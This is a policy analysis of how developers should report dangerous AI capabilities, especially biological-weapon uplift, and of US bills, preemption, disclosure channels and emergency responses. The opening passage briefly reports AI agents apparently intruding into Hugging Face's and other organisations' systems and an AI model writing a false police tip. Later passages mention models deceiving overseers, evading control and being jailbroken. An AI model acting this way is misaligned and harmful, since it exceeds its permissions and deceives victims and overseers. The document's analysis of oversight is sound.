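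The main difference between an intrusion and the discovery of a dangerous model capability is that an intrusion has a victim who can report it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage. OpenAI could not have kept that break-in secret. If a developer finds that its unreleased model gives novices serious help with a biological weapon, there is no victim to raise the alarm. Outside testers or an employee might do so, but only if the company gave them access to the results.

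Even the victims of the 2026 incidents did not reliably detect them. Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Philadelphia's spam filter stopped the false tip, but the police did not know that an AI model had written it until Anthropic told them. If organisations can miss events on their own computers, governments are even less likely to notice a capability that exists only in a developer's test results.

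With an intrusion, investigators can also look up when the agent entered the system, and the owner can close the flaw. Biological ability may instead emerge gradually over several versions of a model, so a company can argue in good faith about when it "discovered" the danger. A notice period for capability findings would work better if it started at a recorded event, such as the day a test score passed a preset limit.

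The US demand for prompt notice concerns incidents, which involve harm to repair and failures that could recur. A capability finding may involve neither. Merken and Scarcella found no broad American duty to publicly disclose alarming new capabilities before they cause concrete harm. Michael could ask for such findings in his reporting system, but a developer could decline without breaking federal law unless Congress made reporting them mandatory.

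## Bills in Congress that would create a federal duty to report

No federal statute generally requires a developer to tell the government when its tests reveal an alarming capability. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report some of these results until Trump revoked it. In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force demanded notice of incidents, but no statute backed the demand. When Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced a reporting bill in June, his office argued that the country had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong", according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

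Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, is one of four main proposals. The broadest is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wrote. The American AI Security Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. All four were still proposals after the November elections.

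| Proposal | What triggers a report | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What the government could do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Theft of weights, loss of control, deception by a model, catastrophic harm | Developer to Commerce | 72 hours | Suspend or restrict the model by emergency order |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities, near misses, theft of weights, attempts to evade control | Developer to Commerce | 7 days | Investigate, warn other agencies and inform Congress |
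| American AI Security Act | A planned release | Developer to the NSA | Before release, with 30 to 60 days for review | Recommend changes, which the developer must generally make before release |
| Anthropic's draft | Major safety incidents; imminent risks | Developer for incidents, registered evaluators for imminent risks; both to Commerce | 72 hours for evaluators | Ask a federal judge to stop the model |

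### What would happen to a biological finding

In the example from the section on state laws, a developer's testers find that an unreleased model that nobody has misused gives beginners substantial help with biological weapons. California's SB 53 does not treat this as an incident. Of the four federal proposals, only Moran's would clearly make the finding itself a reason to report.

Moran's bill covers capabilities that could "materially enable or accelerate" the development, acquisition or use of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The capability must give people help they would otherwise lack, on a scale or at a level that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that its model had such a capability. This duty would apply even if the developer had not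 released the model and no one had come to harm.

The bill also covers near misses in which something other than the developer's safeguards prevented the harm. If a released model helped someone plan a biological attack that failed only because that person could not do the laboratory work, the developer would have to report the episode, although California law would normally not count it as an incident.

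It is less certain that Moran's bill would have covered Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent. Their developers said they could not rule out a dangerous capability, which is weaker than believing the model had one. However, the bill refers to capabilities that "could" help, and it would direct Commerce to make early reporting easy even when the facts are incomplete. Commerce could settle the question by stating in its guidelines that a developer must report once its tests can no longer rule out the capability.

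Commerce would also decide which models the bill covers, using "capability or other thresholds". It could therefore include specialised biological models, which SB 53 and the European rules largely leave out. The duty would depend on how well Commerce chose the thresholds, which it would have to do within 180 days of enactment.

The FRONTIER Act is instead modelled closely on SB 53, but it would fix several of that law's weaknesses. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report, starting when it learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, which is a clearer starting point than SB 53's "discover". The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that an earlier draft, from June, allowed 15 days. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death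 or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

But the bill's definition of an incident does not include a dangerous capability, so the biological finding would have to reach Commerce through one of the three other routes the FRONTIER Act provides.

The first is a summary of catastrophic risks from a large developer's internal use of its models, due at least every three months. As in California, a developer could argue that the danger from future customers does not arise from internal use. The bill would also create a confidential channel for reports on catastrophic risk of any kind, but it sets a schedule only for the internal-use summaries.

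The second route is through an outside evaluator. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an evaluator licensed by Commerce. The evaluator would report to Commerce at least every six months. It would also have to report within seven days if new capabilities invalidated its earlier approval of the developer's safeguards, and within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

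This is a promising way to learn about capabilities before release, because the evaluator would see unredacted results and report to Commerce and the company at the same time. But it depends on the evaluator's view of the safeguards. If a developer responded to its biological finding by adding strong filters, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, the evaluator might reasonably conclude that the risk was still acceptable, and Commerce might then hear nothing until the next six-monthly report. The duty to hire an evaluator could also begin as late as a year after Commerce issued its first licence.

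The third route is the report that a developer would have to publish when it releases a model. The developer could redact the published version but would have to send Commerce the full one. This is a clear improvement on SB 53, which lets companies keep the redacted parts to themselves. Officials still might not receive the finding until release day, as under the European code.

Gottheimer's bill would require developers of covered models to give the NSA access to each new model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk. The NSA would therefore receive biological test results whether or not the developer considered them dangerous. The review would cover whether a model could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons or cyberattacks. MeriTalk's account does not list nuclear weapons, the hazard for which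 government testers have the greatest advantage over companies. The NSA might also learn of a finding months after testers made it, because the review depends on a planned release.

Anthropic's draft has the same gap as SB 53. According to Baker Botts, developers would have to report major safety incidents, and the registered evaluators would have to report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. A model that could help a beginner make a weapon is not obviously an imminent risk if nobody outside the company can use it. Developers would have to publish reports on new models, so the finding might become known at release. The draft also limits the grounds for stopping a model to biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. Dangerous help with chemical or radiological weapons would not be grounds for stopping a model, even though Amazon's experiment found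 its clearest uplift in radiological planning.

Other members of Congress have proposed narrower measures. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell that would require prompt reports of dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards. A universal jailbreak of a model's biological filters would probably count as a safeguard failure, but the law firm does not list biological capabilities among the things that must be reported. A bill from Representative Deborah Ross would make it easier to report AI flaws voluntarily.

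### Federal law and the states

The fiercest dispute is over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters want one set of rules for companies that operate nationally. Representative Erin Houchin, who co-sponsored the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. She argued that such a patchwork would slow American companies while doing little for consumers.

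Opponents reply that states are the only governments in the country to have passed such laws. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports their concern that the June draft would stop states from adopting stronger safety rules. The House Democrats' commission on AI, which Gottheimer and two colleagues lead, did not support the draft either, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected an earlier attempt at preemption by 99 votes to 1.

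The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act's override has no end date but covers fewer subjects. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. The word "new" makes it somewhat unclear whether the bill would affect existing laws. Trahan's office expected it to federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

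For CBRN reporting, the bill's most serious problem is that it would preempt more state law than its own reporting duty would replace. It does not treat a dangerous test result as a reportable incident, but it would bar states from requiring developers to report test results or any other event that bears on a model's potential for catastrophic harm. California would probably have to abandon the stronger measures that Governor Newsom's expert group recommended in November, including a 48-hour deadline and unredacted findings from independent verifiers.

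States would keep some access to information under the FRONTIER Act. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries that developers send to Commerce, and could sue companies that broke the reporting rules. But attorneys general do not run hospitals or emergency services, so each would need a way to pass an urgent biological report to the state's health department.

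Houchin has a point about incident reports. During an emergency, a company should not have to work out which state needs notice within 72 hours and which within 15 days. A single federal form and deadline would solve this without preventing states from asking for more. Trahan has moved in that direction since the election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and could close the biological gap if she included capability findings.

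Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would replace parts of SB 53, a state law that the company supported in 2025.

### Reporting or permission

The proposals also differ over whether the government should only receive information or should have to approve a model before release. Moran's bill is the least restrictive. It would let Commerce demand records, issue subpoenas and seek penalties of up to $2 million a day from a company that failed to report, but would give it no power to stop a model. Mark Beall, who leads the advocacy group AI Policy Network, praised the bill for giving the government a view of dangerous capabilities "without dictating how companies innovate".

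Gottheimer's bill would have the NSA review a model before the public can use it. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk. That would make the review close to a licence. The review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. When he announced the bill, Gottheimer said it "isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

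This kind of review could prevent harm that a report would only describe. It could also delay useful models, including ones that help defend against disease, and Trump's June order specifically ruled out mandatory licensing. Gottheimer's bill limits the delay by letting a company release its model if the government misses the deadline. This protects companies from a slow agency, but if the NSA is understaffed, a dangerous model could be released before the agency finishes testing it.

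The FRONTIER Act would let companies release models without prior approval, but the Secretary of Commerce could intervene during development or after release. If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The company would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close to wait. A longer order would require written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

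Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. before it could stop a model, and would bar every other federal agency from suspending one. An Anthropic spokesperson said the proposal would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Requiring Commerce to go to court first protects companies from political pressure, which Anthropic has reason to fear after its dispute with the Pentagon. But a judge would have to assess disputed biological evidence quickly, and someone could be using the model in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act's sequence is better suited to an emergency, because the Secretary acts first and must justify the decision soon afterwards.

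Developers would still need to report after a model's release, even if it had passed a strict review beforehand. Commenting on an earlier bill, Daniel Ho of Stanford University said that testing before deployment is important "but it is not enough", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. He urged Congress to add reporting of harmful events so that the government could keep learning about the technology. A model's biological risk can change after release when someone finds a jailbreak or connects the model to a new tool, and the NSA would not see such a change in a 30-day review.

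### Which agency could understand a report

Moran's bill, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft all send reports to Commerce. The department already houses CAISI, and companies are used to working with it. The June draft would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. The draft was later split into 11 bills. The one that carries the reporting duties, the FRONTIER Act, relies instead on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

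Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The NSA, his choice, is well suited to cyberattacks and work with classified information, but less so to biology and chemistry. The bill would have Commerce write the regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, so it could bring in experts from elsewhere.

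Two other departments could receive reports. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 would put the Energy Department in charge of evaluating advanced AI. The department has the strongest case on nuclear weapons because it includes the National Nuclear Security Administration. However, Biometric Update notes that the bill provides for annual updates to Congress but not a standing system for reporting incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and Democrat Ted Lieu, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order shutdowns and require companies to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

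A single entry point at Commerce is sensible because a developer that has just found a problem should not have to choose between agencies. But no one department has the expertise for all four CBRN hazards, so the law would also need to name the specialists who must see each type of report and set a deadline for getting it to them. Moran's bill permits but does not require Commerce to share reports with other federal agencies. Neither his bill nor the FRONTIER Act names the Department of Health and Human Services as a recipient, although that department would have a central role in responding to an outbreak.

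### Words that decide what counts

Several of the bills rely on terms that officials and companies could interpret very differently. Moran's bill depends on "serious risks" and "uplift" but defines neither term and sets no baseline for measuring uplift. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether they had to report.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem, which California's SB 53 mostly avoids. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon, while the federal bill refers to assistance "that is not publicly available". Under both, a developer cannot excuse information its model provides because a rival's chatbot also provides it, but the federal bill has no such rule for assistance. A developer could therefore argue that its model's step-by-step troubleshooting is publicly available because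 a competitor's model already offers it to anyone. If that argument were accepted, each new model release would expand what counts as publicly available.

The meaning of "imminent catastrophic risk" is just as uncertain. The bill defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable chance of great harm. On a literal reading, a model that could help beginners make weapons presents such a risk as soon as it exists, which would give the Secretary power over many models. A court might instead require evidence that somebody was about to use the model, which might prevent any action until an attack was close.

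There is a reasonable case for broad language, because Congress changes laws slowly and a precise test for biological uplift written in 2026 could be useless by 2028. Moran's bill handles this better by requiring Commerce to describe clearly what companies must report. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary update some rules but does not allow the computing and spending thresholds to be lowered, only raised. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Commerce could not extend the law to cover those models. Congress could solve most of these problems by requiring a fixed baseline for uplift and letting Commerce raise or lower the thresholds.

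### Secrecy and protection for companies

Moran's bill would exempt reports from public records requests. It would also prevent courts from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and prevent governments from using its contents to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action. These protections address Kolt and colleagues' concern that companies would expose themselves to lawsuits by reporting. A company would still be liable for what it had done if someone proved the case with independent evidence.

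The ban on using reports to regulate could block some emergency measures. The bill lets agencies use a report to respond to, mitigate or prevent a danger to public safety, but an order to fix a biological safeguard could be seen as both mitigation and regulation. A company might challenge such an order in court. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that emergency measures do not count as regulation.

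Outsiders would learn very little under Moran's bill. Commerce would inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if a report involved an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days otherwise. The biological finding would probably fall into the slower group, since nobody had yet misused the model. The bill requires no public count of reports, so voters could not tell whether companies were using the system or whether Commerce was acting on the reports.

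The FRONTIER Act would combine private reports with more public information. Companies would publish redacted audits, and from 2028 Commerce would give Congress and the president a yearly summary of incidents without company names. The Secretary would have to publish long-term orders against a model, but not the initial 45-day orders. Keeping those initial orders secret could prevent attackers from learning which model was dangerous. Congressional committees would still be told of them within three days.

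### The whistleblower bill

An employee might report a finding that their company did not. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal AI law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

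The bill covers contractors and former employees, whom SB 53's new protections leave out. It offers no financial reward but would give people six years to bring a claim.

Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block, but it was still pending in early November. The bill has become more important since the summer because the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan included whistleblower protections, as Semafor reported, but the FRONTIER Act does not.

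### After the November elections

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and wants federal rules on transparency, whistleblowers and independently verified safety standards.

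Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Moran's bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June with no other sponsor, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act went to the same committee in July and had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a combined package that the House could vote on in December. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill only on 10 November, and it went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

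Moran will have a new platform in that Congress, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which he leads with two Democrats. Its more than two dozen House members plan to help write AI bills and investigate incidents as they happen. The caucus could revive his reporting bill, which would require less of companies than rival bills and do the most to reveal biological findings early.

Democrats cannot pass a law alone. Under the Senate's usual rules, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes needed to end debate. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him if every member voted. His administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight, although it has demanded prompt notice of incidents. A narrow duty to report might therefore be easier for him to accept than Gottheimer's review or the Ban Artificial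 Superintelligence Act, in which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Trahan may advance her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by 1 December.

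## What a government could do with a report in an emergency

What a government can do with a report depends largely on when it arrives. Months before an attack, a capability finding can guide preparation. Within hours or days of a suspicious conversation, a misuse referral can start an investigation. After an attack, the developer's records can help responders work out what the attacker was trying to make and who else was involved. Different officials do each job, so one filing to a commerce department or a state emergency office will rarely serve them all.

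No public account of the American, British or European schemes describes a developer's CBRN report changing a government's response. Such cases may have gone unreported, since officials would have good reason to keep them secret. For now, the argument for these uses rests on proposals, experience with outbreaks and the condition of the systems that would have to respond.

### Months ahead

Suppose a health ministry learns in March that a model due for release in June can help people with little training solve laboratory problems. The ministry doesn't know whether anyone will misuse the model, but it can rely less on a lack of training to stop those who try.

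Intelligence agencies could be the first to act on the finding. They may have given low priority to a group that wants to cause mass harm but has no biologist, and the finding is a reason to reassess it. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports that attackers are widely expected to use biological agents covertly, which makes timely detection and attribution central to any response.

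Companies that make synthetic DNA to order could also act. Many compare orders with lists of known pathogens and toxins. But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that much of the American market does this voluntarily, because federal funding conditions apply only to researchers who receive the money. The lists also work least well against anything new. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that sequences designed with AI can evade traditional screening. A report that a model had become good at biological design would therefore give companies a reason to check what a sequence does, as well as what it resembles, and to check more carefully who is ordering it.

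Governments are considering compulsory rules for DNA suppliers. A 2026 Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require them to screen orders and customers. The EU's draft Biotech Act would require them to verify that customers have a legitimate need and to report suspicious transactions. It would also create an advisory group that could alert EU institutions to a dangerous biological AI model. This might partly make up for the AI Act's weak coverage of such models.

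Disease surveillance takes longer to improve. During the Covid-19 pandemic, sewage testing detected the virus four to seven days before clinical cases surged. But the national sewage testing network covers about 42% of the US population, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, and it mainly tests for known pathogens. If a capability finding pointed to a particular type of threat, officials could add a test for it. A more general finding would require sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which costs much more. But in 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, most of it from grants for disease monitoring and laboratories. A court has blocked those grant cuts in 23 states and the District of Columbia while a lawsuit continues.

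A government that received a worrying finding about an AI model's capabilities could settle emergency permissions before it needed them, at very little cost. The United States and South Korea detected their first Covid-19 cases on the same day in January 2020, and their laboratories had the same technology. South Korea already had emergency rules that let private laboratories start testing quickly, and it was running about 20,000 tests a day by mid-February. American laboratories could not use their own tests on patients without emergency authorisation until the government relaxed its policy late that month.

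Medical supplies are the slowest part of an emergency response. The US Strategic National Stockpile holds finished products, which are of little use against a threat that nobody anticipated. Scientists designed Covid-19 vaccine candidates in days, but manufacturers took another year to produce enough doses for the whole country. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose paying biotechnology companies to keep capacity in reserve, much as US airlines commit aircraft to the military in return for regular government business. A report of a dangerous AI capability could persuade a finance ministry to sign these contracts a year earlier, though it would not speed up production itself.

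The finding might also be wrong, or describe an ability that makes little difference outside a test. Even on weak evidence, a government can justify better sewage monitoring and spare vaccine capacity, because they also help against natural outbreaks. It needs stronger evidence to justify a stockpile that works against only one threat, since the money is wasted if that threat never appears.

All of these measures concern biology. Sending every CBRN report to the health department would put some of them in front of the wrong people. A chemical finding would matter more to the suppliers of controlled ingredients and to hospitals that keep antidotes. A radiological finding should go to the regulators who license radioactive material, and they could check security at the sites that hold it.

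### One intake point

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is the most detailed plan for getting a finding to the right people. It proposes that anyone who discovers a dangerous capability, whether a developer or an independent researcher, should report it to one coordinating office in the US government. The office would decide which reports matter and pass those on to "defenders", the agencies able to respond.

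Each type of threat would have a working group of defenders led by a named agency. The proposal treats the lack of a responsible agency as a problem in itself. A related memo from the Federation of American Scientists warns that without clear ownership, threats are likely to arise before defenders have had time to prepare countermeasures. IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security receive the reports. This Commerce Department bureau ran the survey under Biden's order, so it had some experience collecting reports, but not responding to outbreaks.

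The coordinator could easily receive too many reports. Experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed repeatedly said that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions may lead a company to report everything if it fears punishment for staying silent, or nothing if it doubts its legal protection. Under the proposal, developers and agencies would therefore agree on common terms for describing a capability and ranking its urgency. The approach is modelled on a method that software security teams use to decide which flaws to deal with first.

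Defenders would learn of a capability before the public did, to give them as much time as possible to respond. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues for even earlier sharing, with developers reporting the precursors of a dangerous capability as soon as they identify them, before deployment. This would suit biology well, because preparation takes so long. It would also produce more false alarms, since some precursors will not develop into a dangerous capability, and the coordinator would need to label precursor reports clearly as early signs.

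Early reports can also help defenders, who may be able to use the same capability. In O'Brien and colleagues' cyber example, a developer finds before release that its model is good at attacking software, and the government and AI companies use the model to protect critical infrastructure. Similarly, a health agency that learns what a new model can do may want access to it for designing treatments. In May 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that it offers to vetted biodefence organisations and allied governments but not to the general public.

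### Why a biological weakness is not like a software flaw

Coordinated disclosure comes from software security. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker writes a fix, users install it, and the researcher then publishes the details. The flaw only has to stay secret until the fix is ready. Publishing the details after that does limited harm and pushes slow companies to act.

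Part of an AI developer's problem fits this pattern. A jailbreak that gets past a model's biological filters is a product flaw that the developer can often block within days or weeks, so it makes sense to report the jailbreak privately, fix it and describe it later in general terms.

The underlying capability is different because, if a model can guide a beginner through dangerous work, an attacker would exploit people's vulnerability to disease, which no company can fix with an update. A vaccine may take months to develop and longer to manufacture, and for some threats there may never be one. There is no date after which publishing the details becomes safe. In O'Brien and colleagues' biological example, an improved open-source design tool meaningfully helps with designing pathogens, and governments respond by tracking progress and gradually developing countermeasures.

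A fix to one model may also leave others exposed. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) notes that some flaws transfer between AI systems, which makes it riskier to report them before everyone has a remedy. It proposes a disclosure centre that would pass each report to all the companies affected. But the centre could not reach every copy of an open model.

A software flaw is also easier to confirm than a claim about biological uplift. Another engineer can usually reproduce the flaw on the same version of the program, whereas an uplift result depends heavily on the participants and the baseline in the test. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine learning needs its own disclosure process for similar reasons. The software model's single point of contact and practice of private notice are still worth copying,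 but its assumption that a fix will soon end the danger should not carry over to capability findings.

### Hours and days: referring a user

A misuse referral is more like a call about a suspicious purchase than a scientific report. Police need to know who the person is, what he seems to be planning and whether he has begun to obtain materials. They can then interview him, ask a court for a search warrant or contact his suppliers. In the United States, the FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate is better placed than a local police station to judge a biological or radiological case.

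The developer has to decide how much to check before it calls the authorities. For specialised biological models with restricted access, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend human review of suspicious activity, followed by further checks on the user's identity, temporary suspension and, where necessary, referral to the authorities. This order works when a customer's purpose is merely unclear. If somebody appears to be close to harming people, the developer should call immediately and carry out its checks in parallel.

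Suspending the account stops the user from getting more help from the model, but it may also alert the user, who could destroy evidence or move to an open model that nobody monitors. The developer can block dangerous answers immediately and ask investigators whether to close the account. The developer should not keep giving dangerous help to watch what the user does.

False alarms are a bigger problem here than with capability findings, because they affect particular people. Suppose that on a hypothetical service, 10 million people ask about biology in a month and 10 of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others would flag about 10,000 innocent people, mostly students, scientists and novelists. If human reviewers then clear 99% of the innocent users and keep all nine attackers, the police receive about 109 names,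 of which roughly one in 12 is a real threat. Investigators could manage that many names, but not the 10,000 or so that the filter flagged.

O'Brien and colleagues cite the CyberTipline as an example of this problem. Online platforms use this American system to report child sexual abuse material, and it has struggled to manage the reports it receives. A law that punished AI companies for every missed referral but not for careless ones would probably produce the same result. A better rule would require a trained person to review each case and state why the conversation seemed dangerous.

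The referral should also explain what the model can do. An officer who reads a long technical conversation can't easily tell whether the answers were useful or nonsense. If the developer already has a capability finding about the model, the officer could use one paragraph from it to decide whether to treat the user as a fantasist or as someone who may now be able to carry out his plan.

### One example under three sets of rules

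A hypothetical case shows how poorly the existing deadlines fit these uses. A large developer sells a model in California, New York and the EU. On day 0 it finds that the model gives expert-level help with biological weapons, which its pre-release tests had missed. On day 10 its staff find a user who appears to be acting on that help, though nobody has been hurt.

The time limits come from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff. It describes New York's RAISE Act as quite similar to California's SB 53 apart from its shorter deadline and more detailed frameworks, so the table is based on the assumption that the two laws define incidents in the same way. The table also includes RAISE as if it were already in force, although the law takes effect in January 2027.

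| Event and rule | Is a report due? | By when, and to whom? | Who could act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, SB 53 | Not as an incident, because there is no harm; perhaps in a summary of internal use | Next quarterly summary, to Cal OES | The developer; Cal OES could do little |
| Day 0, RAISE | Probably not | No deadline | The developer |
| Day 0, EU code | Yes, as an update to the Model Report | "Reasonable" time to revise it, then five business days, to the AI Office | The AI Office, which could ask questions or test the model |
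| Day 10, SB 53 | Unclear, because an unused weapon may not count as an incident | If it counts: day 11 to police or another suitable authority, and day 25 to Cal OES | Police |
| Day 10, RAISE | Unclear, for the same reason | If it counts: day 13, to the state's Department of Financial Services | Police, if the department or the developer calls them |
| Day 10, EU code | Not as a serious incident; perhaps as another update to the Model Report | No fixed date, to the AI Office | Police, but only if the developer calls them |

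On day 0, only the European code clearly requires the developer to tell a government anything, and it sets no firm deadline. The user could be discovered before the AI Office had received the updated report. On day 10, when the police could do the most, none of the three rules clearly requires the developer to call them. A responsible company would call anyway, but legal duties exist partly to deal with companies that hesitate.

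The rules become much clearer once people are hurt. Suppose that on day 20 the user makes 60 people seriously ill, and the developer realises the same day that its model was involved. New York would require a report by day 23. California would require one by day 35, with notice to a suitable authority by day 21 if lives were still at risk. The European limit would also be day 35, or day 30 if someone had died. By day 35, hospitals would have been treating patients for about two weeks.

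Other proposals would do better in the first 10 days. Representative Moran's bill would require a report on the capability by day 7. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to require developers, cloud providers and research institutions to report both demonstrated dangerous capabilities and evidence of malicious biological misuse to one federal body. That body could then use the finding from day 0 to judge how seriously to take the user on day 10.

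In seven days, a government could brief intelligence agencies, ask DNA suppliers to recheck recent orders and tell public laboratories what to watch for, though it could not produce a vaccine. If one of those suppliers had already noticed a strange order from the same person, the police might have found him before the developer did.

### After an attack

Once people are ill, doctors need to know what they are treating. The developer's records might show which substance or organism the attacker asked about, which approach he chose and where he got stuck. That could help laboratories choose the right test within hours. The records might also show similar questions from other accounts, which could help police prevent a second attack. But the attacker may have lied to the model or changed his plan, so laboratories would still have to test samples from patients.

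These records could be especially valuable because biological attacks are hard to trace. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that it took nearly 20 years to establish that a 1979 release from a Soviet weapons plant was an accident, and almost a decade to attribute the 2001 letter attacks in the United States. New methods search engineered DNA for signs of a laboratory's habits. In a 2020 challenge, one system identified the right laboratory for 81.9% of the sequences. But it could only recognise laboratories in its training data, and laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from public collections. A dated conversation with an account name would give investigators a separate kind of evidence.

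A record of the attacker's conversations with the model would not always exist. An attacker who ran an open model on his own computer would leave no record with a developer, and one who used a false name might leave little. The company may also have deleted the conversations. Under the European code, developers keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, according to Kodama and Chen, but that documentation can't include conversations deleted before anyone noticed the incident. Keeping every conversation for years would seriously intrude on privacy. A more limited approach would be to preserve conversations that reviewers had already flagged as dangerous, and to agree in advance how investigators could ask for others.

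Responders would then have to decide who could see the material. Police want to protect evidence for a trial, whereas health officials want to share information widely so that doctors can treat people. The United States has a protocol for settling these conflicts, under which health, security and defence officials meet as soon as a suspicious event emerges. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that no single federal authority oversees such protocols and that it is unclear whether officials still practise them. AI companies would be new to such a meeting, so including them in an exercise before a real emergency would help.

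### Who may read the report, and what it should leave out

The official best able to use a report may not have permission to read it. Public health agencies train their staff to recognise disease, but few can combine a laboratory result with secret intelligence about who might want to cause an outbreak. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call for a dedicated HHS team with security clearances to turn classified warnings into public health measures. Until such a team exists, an intelligence agency could receive a developer's finding, add what it knows about a hostile group and produce a document that the relevant health officials are not cleared to read.

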